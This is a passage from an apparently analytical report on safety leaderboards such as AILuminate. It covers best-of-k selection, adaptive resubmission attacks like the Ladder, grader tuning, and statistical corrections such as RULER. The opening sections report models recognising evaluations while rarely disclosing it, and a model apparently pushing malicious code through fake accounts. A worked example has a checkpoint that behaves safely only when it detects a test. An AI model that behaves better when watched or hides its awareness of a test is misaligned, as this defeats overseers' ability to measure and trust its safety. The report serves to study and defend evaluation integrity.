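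Models do not always disclose that they recognise an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). A developer that looked only at what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

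Evaluation awareness is not limited to Anthropic's models. OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

It is less clear how much recognition improves behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness directly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was removed and rarer when it was added. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when they investigated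 its hacking incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and awareness of the test as the possible explanations.

More realistic tests help to some extent. When UK AISI ran real coding tasks in a simulated workplace it had built, models could not reliably tell these runs from the original sessions. But when asked, the models could still tell UK AISI's safety tests from ordinary work, from clues in the tasks themselves.

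Most of this evidence comes from long tasks in which models act as agents. AILuminate's single prompts are also artificial, so a model might recognise them as tests, but that is less likely to change its behaviour if it would refuse a plainly harmful request anyway.

Choosing among checkpoints could make recognition more common. The evidence above doesn't test this, since it compares finished models or changes awareness within a model. But the statistics of best-of-k selection suggest how it could happen. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' violation rates in real use, b the standard deviation of the improvement each one shows only in tests, and e the measurement noise. If the three are independent and roughly normal, the winner's lead over the average variant is about

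a(k) × √(s² + b² + e²).

Only a share s²/(s² + b² + e²) of that lead carries over to real use. With ten variants, s and b both at 0.5 percentage points and e at 0.13, the winner leads by about 1.1 points, of which 0.54 carry over. Almost all of the rest comes from the model behaving better in tests than in real use. Testing the winner again on fresh prompts would remove only the part due to luck, about 0.04 points, because the model would recognise the new test too.

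### An example with three checkpoints

Suppose a developer has three checkpoints of one model and can submit any of them to a leaderboard that uses 12,000 prompts and AILuminate's grading scale. The reference rate is 2%.

Checkpoint A recognises 90% of the prompts as test items. It gives unsafe answers to 0.4% of the prompts it recognises and 4% of the others, so its expected score is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%.

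Checkpoints B and C behave the same way in tests and in use. The third column below shows how each checkpoint would respond to similar prompts from real users, assuming that A never mistakes a real user for a test.

| Checkpoint | Violation rate on the test | Violation rate in use | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.76% | 4% | 5% |
| B | 1.2% | 1.2% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 5% |

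B is the safest in use, but its refusals would drive customers away, so the developer ships C, which did better than A in a trial with real users. If the developer enters A on the leaderboard, it gets a "Very Good", although C would earn only a "Good". A would deserve a "Fair" for its behaviour in use.

Chance plays almost no part in this result, since A would beat B on nearly every sample of 12,000 prompts. If the developer had no checkpoint like A, B would have the best score, and the leaderboard would show a level of safety that customers could get only by accepting far more refusals.

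Testing C would correct the score, as LMArena's test of the public Maverick did. Finding out what is wrong with A is harder, because A would keep doing well on any test it recognised.

OpenAI has a method that might expose a checkpoint like A. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final answer in each, and automatically labelled the results. From these, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These rates are much lower than those in the example because most real conversations involve nothing harmful. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

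Since the prompts come from real conversations, they probably contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. But the method needs a large store of users' conversations, which a developer has and most leaderboard organisers do not.

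## Repeated resubmission to the same test

A developer that tests ten finished checkpoints and publishes the best result is choosing from a fixed set, and the expected-maximum formula gives its average gain from luck. Often, though, a developer tests one version, looks at the score, changes the model and tests again. This is called adaptive resubmission because each entry depends on earlier scores. It can cause adaptive overfitting, in which the model fits the particular items in the test too closely and its score overstates its true performance.

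The studies below all measured adaptive overfitting on capability tests, and the best-known ones are older than today's chatbots.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to climb a leaderboard with no skill at the task. They considered competitions in which entrants label each of n items 0 or 1. The organiser hides the correct labels and reports only each entry's score. The attack has four steps:

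1. Write k sets of answers by flipping a coin for every item.
2. Submit each set and note its score.
3. Discard every set that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

On a test of 1,000 items, the remaining sets are right a little over 51% of the time on average, because the attacker has discarded the low-scoring ones. A majority vote combines these small advantages, which add up in proportion to the number of sets, while the noise from the coin flips grows only with the square root of that number.

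The table below gives the expected results for 1,000 items. True accuracy, meaning accuracy on new items, is 50% throughout.

| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The middle column shows ordinary best-of-k selection, where further submissions soon add little. The last column uses the same submissions plus one more, which is designed using their scores.

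Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final entry scored far too well on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding error is larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels the leaderboard uses. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

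The general reason for the difference is the number of entries that luck could favour. If a developer fixes k entries in advance, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

To keep this chance small as k grows, ε only has to grow like √(log k/n). When entries depend on earlier scores, the last entry could be any of up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ candidates. Mania, Miller and colleagues get this count in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) by noting that each of the k − 1 earlier scores can take n + 1 values. Replacing k with this count turns log k into roughly k log n. Ignoring the log n factor, ε then has to grow like √(k/n), and the coin-flipping attack shows that the error can grow this fast.

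For k = 100 tries on n = 1,000 items, √(log k/n) is about 0.07 and √(k/n) is about 0.3. These figures leave out constants, so they aren't predictions. In the table, the best single score gains 4 percentage points and the majority vote gains 7. Multiplying the number of tries by 100 adds only 2 more points to the best single score, but 39 to the majority vote.

### What an organiser can hold back

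Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, makes the leaderboard reveal less. The organiser sets a step, such as one percentage point, and records the developer's best score. If a new entry beats that score by more than the step, the organiser reveals the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the developer sees its old best score again. A coin-flipping attacker then learns nothing from most submissions and can't tell which ones scored above 50%.

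With a step of one point, a score can improve only about 100 times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score is very likely to be within an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true best, whatever strategy the developer uses. For 100 tries on 1,000 items this is about 0.23, not much better than 0.3. For 10,000 tries it is still only 0.25, while √(k/n) has passed 3, which is meaningless for a score between 0 and 1. The Ladder is therefore mainly useful when developers submit very often.

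Its main drawback is that a developer who makes a small but real improvement sees no change. The organiser also has to choose the step. Blum and Hardt offer a version that chooses it automatically by requiring an improvement of more than one standard error, though they call its statistical test "primarily heuristic". When they used this version to rerun 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, only a few places in the top ten changed.

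A developer with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a different method, the reusable holdout. The developer can study a training set freely, but can reach a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the developer asks for a score, Thresholdout compares the model's results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.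 The threshold is also slightly random, so the developer can't work out the exact holdout score by probing it.

The guarantee is that every answer is very likely to be within a tolerance τ of the truth while the budget lasts. For m questions, a budget of B and a failure chance of β, the holdout needs roughly

(log(m/β)/τ²) × √B

items, leaving out constants and a further logarithm. Fixed entries would need about the first factor anyway, so √B is the price of letting developers adapt.

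Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 variables and random labels. They picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the holdout, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the truth.

That experiment used a holdout of 10,000 items and looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 100 questions to within five percentage points, with a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure, would take about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend those values for direct use. Even so, a tolerance of five points would be useless on a safety leaderboard where violation rates are around 2%.

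### Baidu and the ImageNet server

The best-known case of excessive resubmission is from ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark whose organisers allowed two submissions a week to their test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

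The organisers described two advantages of repeated submission. The team could pick the best of many very similar models (best-of-k selection), which the organisers thought would give "a small but potentially significant advantage". It could also use test results to decide which methods to develop next (adaptive resubmission). The organisers didn't estimate how much either had raised Baidu's score.

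They said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu apologised for the team's exceeding the limit and added a note to its paper. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu then dismissed a team leader after its inquiry concluded that the leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit. AIwire (2015) identified the dismissed scientist as Wu, who denied that the team had broken any rules and called the allegation of cheating baseless.

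A submission limit is simple and inexpensive, but it works only if the organiser knows who controls each account. ImageNet's organisers took more than five months to notice that one team was using several accounts to get around the limit. The organiser of a safety leaderboard that tests a few dozen commercial systems would find this easier to track, since it usually deals with each company directly.

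### Why ordinary reuse has done little damage

Several studies from 2019 found that years of repeated testing had not ruined popular benchmarks, which suggests that adaptive overfitting is not common. However, this evidence is old and comes from image classifiers and conventional prediction contests rather than safety tests.

Kaggle provides a natural experiment because it splits each test set in two. Entrants see scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part decides the winner at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of them, entries did about as well on the private part as on the public part. The top submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but it usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.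 The few competitions with large gaps mostly had tiny test sets or a public part that differed systematically from the private one. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and AILuminate's official test has 12,000.

However, Kaggle's rules may explain some of this. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and the entrants knew a hidden test set would decide the prizes, so they had little reason to chase lucky public scores. Entrants have more reason to do so on a safety leaderboard with no second test, where they are ranked only by the public score.

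In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied benchmarks with no private test data. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by repeating the original data collection steps as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, which looks at first like severe overfitting.

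But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the best ones lost the least accuracy. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Overfitting should have made later models gain less on new images than on old ones, because their developers had had more time to adapt to the old test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. This is good evidence that the rankings were sound, though the old accuracy figures would have misled anyone who took them literally.

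Similarity between models is part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models make the same mistakes, each extra try adds little chance of a high score by luck, as with a developer's correlated variants. By their calculation, similarity allows about four times as many models to be evaluated on a test set at the same level of accuracy.

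Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves, even when the leaderboard shows them every score.

### Newer evidence from language models

The 2026 evidence on language models is mixed, but the harm from ordinary tuning still looks small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks, three of them language tasks. For each model design, they tried 30 random training settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every task, but usually by less than other sources of noise. The ranking of designs hardly changed when all of them had the same advantage.

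This is only partly reassuring for a voluntary leaderboard. A developer that tunes on the test still has an unfair advantage over one that doesn't. The settings were also drawn at random and fixed in advance, so the experiment measures selection and provides little evidence about adaptation. The language models had at most 142 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine learning research, cites a 2025 reanalysis that similarly found overfitting from tuning to be common and usually mild, but occasionally severe. Developers can also adapt to a test without retraining. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes systems that reuse benchmark items to search for better instructions or examples to give a model. Software can run such a search far more often than a person would resubmit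 by hand.

Deliberate attacks work much better than ordinary tuning. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) adapted the coin-flipping attack to language models. They used a random rule to decide which of two existing models answers each prompt. They submitted thousands of such rules, kept the promising ones and combined them by majority vote. They then checked whether the final system was a "false winner", meaning that it ranked first on the reused items but not on a held-out set.

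They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard shows only new records in the overall score, much like the Ladder without a minimum step. In the other, it shows an entry's scores on every task, unless an earlier entry did at least as well on all of them and better on one.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, scores by task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
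| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

No final system ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than any organiser would knowingly accept from one developer. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

Allouah and Duchi's result weakens the idea that developers protect a benchmark by responding only to clear improvements. When a leaderboard has many scores, an entry that is mediocre overall can set a record on one of them, and each record reveals something about the hidden items. They prove that, in the worst case, the test size needed rises exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √k growth of unrestricted adaptive testing. The benchmarks they attacked had five to ten criteria, while AILuminate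 grades twelve hazards.

The same attack could in principle lower a measured violation rate. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of a 12,000-prompt test, never on the same prompts, and each always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A developer could combine them with random rules, without seeing the prompts. If the organiser returned exact scores, the majority vote would have a measured rate of about 1.6% after 100 submissions and 0.8% after 1,000, but it would still fail on 2% of new prompts.

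### AILuminate's practice and official tests

AILuminate guards against repeated resubmission with a separate set of practice prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, lists four versions of the test. The last column of the table comes from its FAQ.

| Version | Prompts | Grader | What the developer sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source | Result for each prompt |
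| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source | Result for each prompt |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | Result for each prompt |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private grader | Grades only |

MLCommons' FAQ says that the practice and official prompt sets are disjoint, with 12,000 prompts each. MLCommons also says that the online practice test uses about half of "the full benchmark prompt set", which seems to conflict with the FAQ if the "full" set means the official prompts. It probably means all 24,000 prompts, since half of that is 12,000, the number the guide gives for online practice.

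If online practice used 6,000 of the official prompts, half of any lucky gain on them would carry over to the official score. A developer that picked the best of ten equally good variants with a 2% violation rate would gain about 0.28 percentage points in practice and about 0.14 on the official score. If the two sets share no prompts, the expected carry-over from luck with the prompts is zero.

The descriptions of the demo also conflict. The FAQ says the demo's prompts come from the practice test, while the guide says they come from the official test. The FAQ is probably right, because the guide also lists the official prompts as confidential and the demo prompts as openly licensed.

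A developer learns very little from the official test, which returns one overall grade and twelve hazard grades. MLCommons will not disclose which prompts the system failed. Thirteen grades with five possible values each carry at most about 30 bits of information. A practice run labels 12,000 responses as acceptable or not, providing up to about 1,700 bits for a system with a 2% violation rate. Like the Ladder, grades also hide small changes, although a developer whose system is near a grade boundary can still learn something when the grade changes.

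MLCommons encourages repeated practice by telling developers they can keep using the practice tool until a model is ready. The tool's open-source version allows unlimited offline runs. Neither the guide nor the FAQ gives a limit on online practice or official runs. Possible limits include ImageNet's rule of two submissions a week and a waiting period between submissions, like NIST's.

MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed, then split them into practice and official sets, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Because some prompts may be variants of the same seed, closely related prompts could have ended up in both sets. A model trained on the practice prompts would then have an advantage on some of the official ones, even though the two sets use separate prompts.

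The official prompts also have to be sent to the system being tested, which may run on the developer's own servers, so a developer could record them during its first official run. MLCommons warns against this, but a developer that ignored the warning could use the prompts to prepare for a second run. Google DeepMind (2026) has described "double-blind" evaluations, in which the model runs on the test prompts inside a secure computing environment, so the developer can't read the prompts and the evaluator can't copy the model. This would prevent developers from recording the prompts but wouldn't limit what they learn from repeated scores.

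The shared grader is harder to deal with, because anything a developer learns in online practice about how it grades will also help on the official test. Suppose a system has a measured violation rate of 2%, with 0.8 percentage points from unsafe responses and 1.2 from safe responses that the grader wrongly flags. The developer studies the practice results and finds wording that avoids nearly all the wrong flags. The measured rate falls to 0.9%, and if the reference rate is 2%, the grade rises from "Good" to "Very Good" even though the system is no safer.

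The new score is closer to the true rate of 0.8%, but it makes the system look safer than a competitor that has the same true rate and practised less. A developer could also find wording that gets unsafe responses past the grader, which would be much worse.

### Telling safer models from better-prepared ones

Developers are supposed to use practice results to make their models safer, for example by fixing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about self-harm in a practice run. Whether a fix is real depends on how well it works beyond the prompts and grader that revealed the problem. The table shows the expected results of three kinds of change.

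| Change after a practice run | Practice score | Official score | Safety in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model to handle a whole type of harmful request | Better | Better | Better |
| Train on the practice prompts themselves | Much better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Reword answers to suit the grader | Better | Better | No change |

MLCommons advises developers not to train on the practice prompts, because doing so makes the practice score useless as a guide to the official one. This kind of overfitting is fairly easy to detect. MLCommons balanced the two prompt sets to give similar scores, so a large gap between them suggests overfitting. If a system had a violation rate of 1.2% in practice and 2% on the official test, the gap would be about five standard errors, far too large for chance. The developer would see only a lower grade than it expected, but MLCommons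 offers to investigate when the two grades differ significantly.

Comparing practice and official scores doesn't detect tuning to the grader, because a tuned system does equally well on both. Detecting it would require a new test with new prompts from different writers and a different grader, much as Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. All the systems might do worse on the new test simply because it was harder, but tuning would be a more likely explanation if the systems whose developers had practised most also fell furthest in the ranking. MLCommons runs the online practice service, so it is better placed than outsiders to make that comparison.

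## Correcting published scores for selection

Several statistical methods exist for estimating how much selection may have inflated a score, and they differ mainly in the data they need. None of the evidence for them comes from a safety leaderboard. The leaderboard studies in this section used capability tests, and two of the methods come from economics.

### Why ordinary error bars fail

An ordinary 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either side of a score. It contains the true score 95% of the time, provided that nobody chose the entry because of its score. Suppose instead that a developer tests k equally good variants with independent errors and publishes the best. The error bar then misses the truth whenever the top score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so it contains the true score only about

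0.975ᵏ

of the time. That is 78% for ten variants and 50% for 27.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) examines a case of picking the best of several results. In the 1980s, the JOBSTART trial tested job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US Department of Labor then had the San Jose programme tried at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, and its 95% error bar contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

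Error bars can be wrong even when the sample is large. As with the optimizer's curse, the problem is worst when the gaps between the best candidates are small compared with the standard error, which can happen on a test of any length.

### RULER and the luck of the ranking

Xu and colleagues, who estimated that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, call their method RULER. It takes a table showing how every model did on every task and uses it to simulate new leaderboards. For a test with N tasks, the steps are:

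1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, allowing repeats, with m smaller than N.
2. Score every model on those m tasks and rank the models again.
3. Take the model that now comes first, and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the m tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply the average by √(m/N).

The result is the amount to subtract from the top published score. The same steps work for second place, third place and so on.

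Nobody knows the models' true scores, so RULER uses the full-test scores instead. Step 3 measures how much luck helped the winner of each simulated leaderboard. The multiplication in step 4 is needed because a test with fewer tasks is noisier than the real one.

When two models are nearly tied, the small gap between their published scores is mostly chance, and resampling as many tasks as the real test has treats too much of that gap as real. In a simulation with known true scores, Xu and colleagues found that resampling fewer tasks removed about 85% of the inflation in the winner's score, compared with 68% for full-size resamples. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they drew 268 at a time.

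Across 14 capability benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on a part of LiveBench with 50 tasks. Such adjustments can matter for claims of progress. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that RULER attributes to luck.

The simulated leaderboards also show how secure each rank is. The two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified came top in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the model in third place came top in 26.4%. RULER groups models into a tier when their plausible ranks overlap, which puts 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. Xu and colleagues defined plausible ranks as the middle 80% of each model's simulated ranks. Requiring more certainty, by using the middle 99%, expands the top tier to 29 entries.

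To check the adjustments, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and scored the winner on the other. Before correction, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. RULER reduced this to 0.73. This is good evidence that RULER works on typical leaderboards, but it can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, but RULER subtracted about 0.18.

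RULER corrects only for the bias that comes from ranking the published entries. If a leaderboard has a single model, that model wins every resample and its resampled scores average out to its published score, so the adjustment is zero, even if the developer picked the model from 27 private variants. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting and adaptive submissions can add other biases.

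### How many hidden tries a lead could survive

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its published lead over a competitor stopped being convincing. They call a lead convincing if a lead that large would appear at most 5% of the time when none of the developer's variants was truly better than the competitor.

Let z be the lead divided by its standard error. If the developer made only one try, the lead is convincing when z is at least 1.645. With k equally good variants, the chance that the best one shows a lead of more than z is

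1 − E[Φ((z − √r · H) / √(1 − r))ᵏ].

H is the luck that all the variants share, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and E means the average over H. For a given H, the Φ term is the chance that one variant stays below z, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all do. The correlation between the variants' leads is

r = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (2(1 − c)),

where ρ is the within-family correlation and c is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's.

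The table shows the lead a developer would need after 27 tries if c is 0.5.

| Within-family correlation (ρ) | Lead needed, in standard errors | Number of independent tries with the same effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |

An analyst can work backwards from a published lead to a sensitivity curve, which shows the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead could still hold after correction, at each level of correlation between variants. Some pairs of variants are more alike than others, so the correlation used must be a minimum that every pair meets. Using an average would be unsafe because one unusual variant among many near-copies gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

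Yang and Chen's main example is the top entry on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a capability board. It led the nearest model from another developer by 2.61 standard errors, which looks convincing if the developer tried only one model. After allowing for uncertainty in the standard error and in c, they calculate that the lead could remain convincing with 7 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.42. The minimum correlation rises to 0.56 for 8 variants, 0.71 for 11, and 0.86 for 30.

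Someone who thinks 0.56 is a reasonable minimum correlation can therefore trust this lead if the developer tried up to eight variants. Meta tested 27 on Chatbot Arena, and for the lead to hold with that many, the minimum correlation would have to be about 0.85. The highest minimum Yang and Chen measured among 12 model families on the same board was 0.79. The curve doesn't show how many variants this developer tried, and it may well have been only one.

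Nearly all one-place leads on the board were too small to distinguish from noise, whether or not developers had hidden other tries. Of 394 leads between neighbouring entries from different developers, 391 fell short of 1.645 standard errors, even assuming a single try. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

If we assume 27 hidden tries and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the three remaining leads are also no longer statistically significant. The formula does not apply to the third because the two models' scores are too strongly correlated. That lead passes the Bonferroni correction, a simpler method that divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tries. Bonferroni is safe at any correlation, but it requires a larger lead than necessary when variants are similar.

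Whether a lead is convincing can depend on which correlation is used. In the family where Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 for pooled answers and 0.46 for leaderboard scores, 0.46 is the right figure for judging a lead in leaderboard scores. With 27 tries and c at 0.5, a lead of 2.5 standard errors would be convincing at a correlation of 0.90 but not at 0.46.

But the 0.46 correlation assumes that a fresh test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen also let the mix of subjects in the general knowledge part vary, the correlation rose to 0.92. Anyone correcting scores on a safety leaderboard would face a similar choice between assuming new prompts on the same topics and assuming new topics.

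### When every candidate's score is known

Someone who can see the losing candidates' scores can make a more exact correction. Andrews and colleagues treat the winner's score as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. Their corrected estimate is the true score that would make the observed score the median of this cut-off curve.

If the errors are independent and all the standard errors are equal, the correction depends only on the gap between the top two. For a gap of d standard errors, the amount to subtract is t standard errors, where

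1 − Φ(t) = ½ × [1 − Φ(t − d)].

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract from the winner's score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 standard errors | 2.6 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.03 |

Near-ties therefore produce very large corrections and very wide corrected error bars. In a second application, Andrews and colleagues studied the choice of neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas based on how well poor children who grew up there did as adults. Without correction, the chosen neighbourhoods appeared to raise a child's adult income by 12.3 percentile points on average, with an interval 1.1 points wide. The corrected estimate was 8.2 points, with an interval 21.5 points wide.

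They recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first rules out true values that are implausibly far from the observed score, then applies the cut-off curve to the rest. This gave an estimate of 10.3 points with an interval 3.6 points wide. The hybrid method's guarantee is weaker, because its interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average across possible winners, but not necessarily for each particular winner.

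In the JOBSTART trial, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the cut-off and hybrid methods changed its estimate by at most $3. Luck in picking the winner therefore can't explain why the programme failed elsewhere. Likewise, a model may do worse on a second test because its first score was lucky, or because the second test measured something different.

A simpler option is to choose the winner on half the data and measure it on the other half. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse, as any shorter test would. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data lowered the true benefit of the selected site by more than a quarter.

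A developer could use any of these methods on its own variants, and an organiser could use them on the entries in its table. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) covers entries below first place with a related method. Outside readers can't correct for private variants because they don't have the rejected variants' scores.

### A higher bar for everyone

Another approach is to demand stronger evidence from everyone, assuming they have all searched for a good result. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, point out that it isn't enough to assume a fixed number of tries, say ten, because people facing a higher bar will try more often.

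They model a scientist who keeps running studies until one gives a statistically significant result or time runs out. Let γ be the chance of finishing each study in time, and α the intended rate of false positives, such as 5%. To achieve that rate in spite of the searching, a journal would have to judge each result by the stricter level

α × (1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of social and medical studies that researchers abandon. With γ at roughly 0.8, the formula roughly divides the significance level by five, so a 5% test becomes a 1% test and the lead needed rises from 1.65 to 2.31 standard errors. That lead is still enough if the tries are positively correlated, as a developer's variants usually are.

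The method is attractive for leaderboards because readers don't need to know the number of tries or the correlation. But the rule of dividing by five is based on scientists, who run out of time and money, while a developer with an automated test can easily try again. The lead needed rises to 2.79 standard errors if γ is 0.95 and to 3.28 if γ is 0.99. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the rule protects readers only if something makes further tries difficult.

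The model also fits grades better than ranks. A developer trying for a "Very Good" may well stop once it gets one, as a scientist might after getting a significant result, but a developer competing for first place can always gain from a higher score.

### Trying the methods on AILuminate

AILuminate's public table gives only grades, so outsiders cannot apply any of these methods to it as designed. The table below lists the missing information.

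| Method | What it corrects for | Data it needs | Who could have the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RULER | Ranking the displayed entries | Every displayed system's result on every prompt | MLCommons |
| Sensitivity curve | An assumed number of hidden variants | Both systems' results on every prompt, and an assumed minimum correlation | MLCommons, except for the correlation |
| Inference on winners | Choosing among known candidates | The score of every candidate, including rejected ones | The developer |
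| Search-robust threshold | An unknown amount of searching | The size of the lead, its standard error, and how easily the developer can try again | MLCommons has the first two |

RULER needs no new model runs, and MLCommons could run it without revealing any prompts because it outputs only adjustments and tiers. The same resamples could show how often each system would keep its grade, which would be more useful on this board than a correction to its rank.

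This would also test the reference rate, which comes from the accessible system in second place and so depends on a ranking. If several accessible systems are nearly tied, the one in second place probably had some good luck, so the reference rate will be too low and the other systems' grades slightly too harsh. With five accessible systems that all have a true rate of 2% and independent errors, the reference rate would be about 0.06 percentage points too low. That error is small, but it could change the grade of a system near a boundary.

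Grades alone are enough for a rough version of Yang and Chen's question. Suppose the reference rate is 2%, so a "Very Good" grade requires a measured violation rate of 1% or less. How high could a system's true violation rate be if it had a 5% chance of earning that grade at least once in k independent tries?

| Tries | Overall grade (12,000 prompts) | Grade for one hazard (1,000 prompts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
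| 1 | 1.16% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.26% | 2.1% |
| 27 | 1.29% | 2.3% |

For the overall grade, hidden tries make little difference. Even a reader who suspects 27 of them can be fairly confident that a "Very Good" system has a true rate below 1.3%. The grade for a single hazard is much weaker evidence. If the reference rate for that hazard is also 2%, a system that got the grade after 27 tries could be less safe than the reference system.

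If tries were correlated, the results would fall between the first and last rows. Like the earlier AILuminate calculations, this one leaves out grader error and assumes a developer could choose among several official runs.

### What no correction can recover

None of these methods can provide a score for a developer that did not submit. RULER would make the same adjustments whether the missing models were excellent or terrible, so readers still have only Manski's wide bounds on the average.

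The corrections also can't reveal what the rejected checkpoints were like. Yang and Chen's method can account for 26 hidden variants, but it can't show whether one of them was safer in use than the one the developer submitted. No correction can help when the tested checkpoint isn't the one released, as with Meta's experimental Llama 4.

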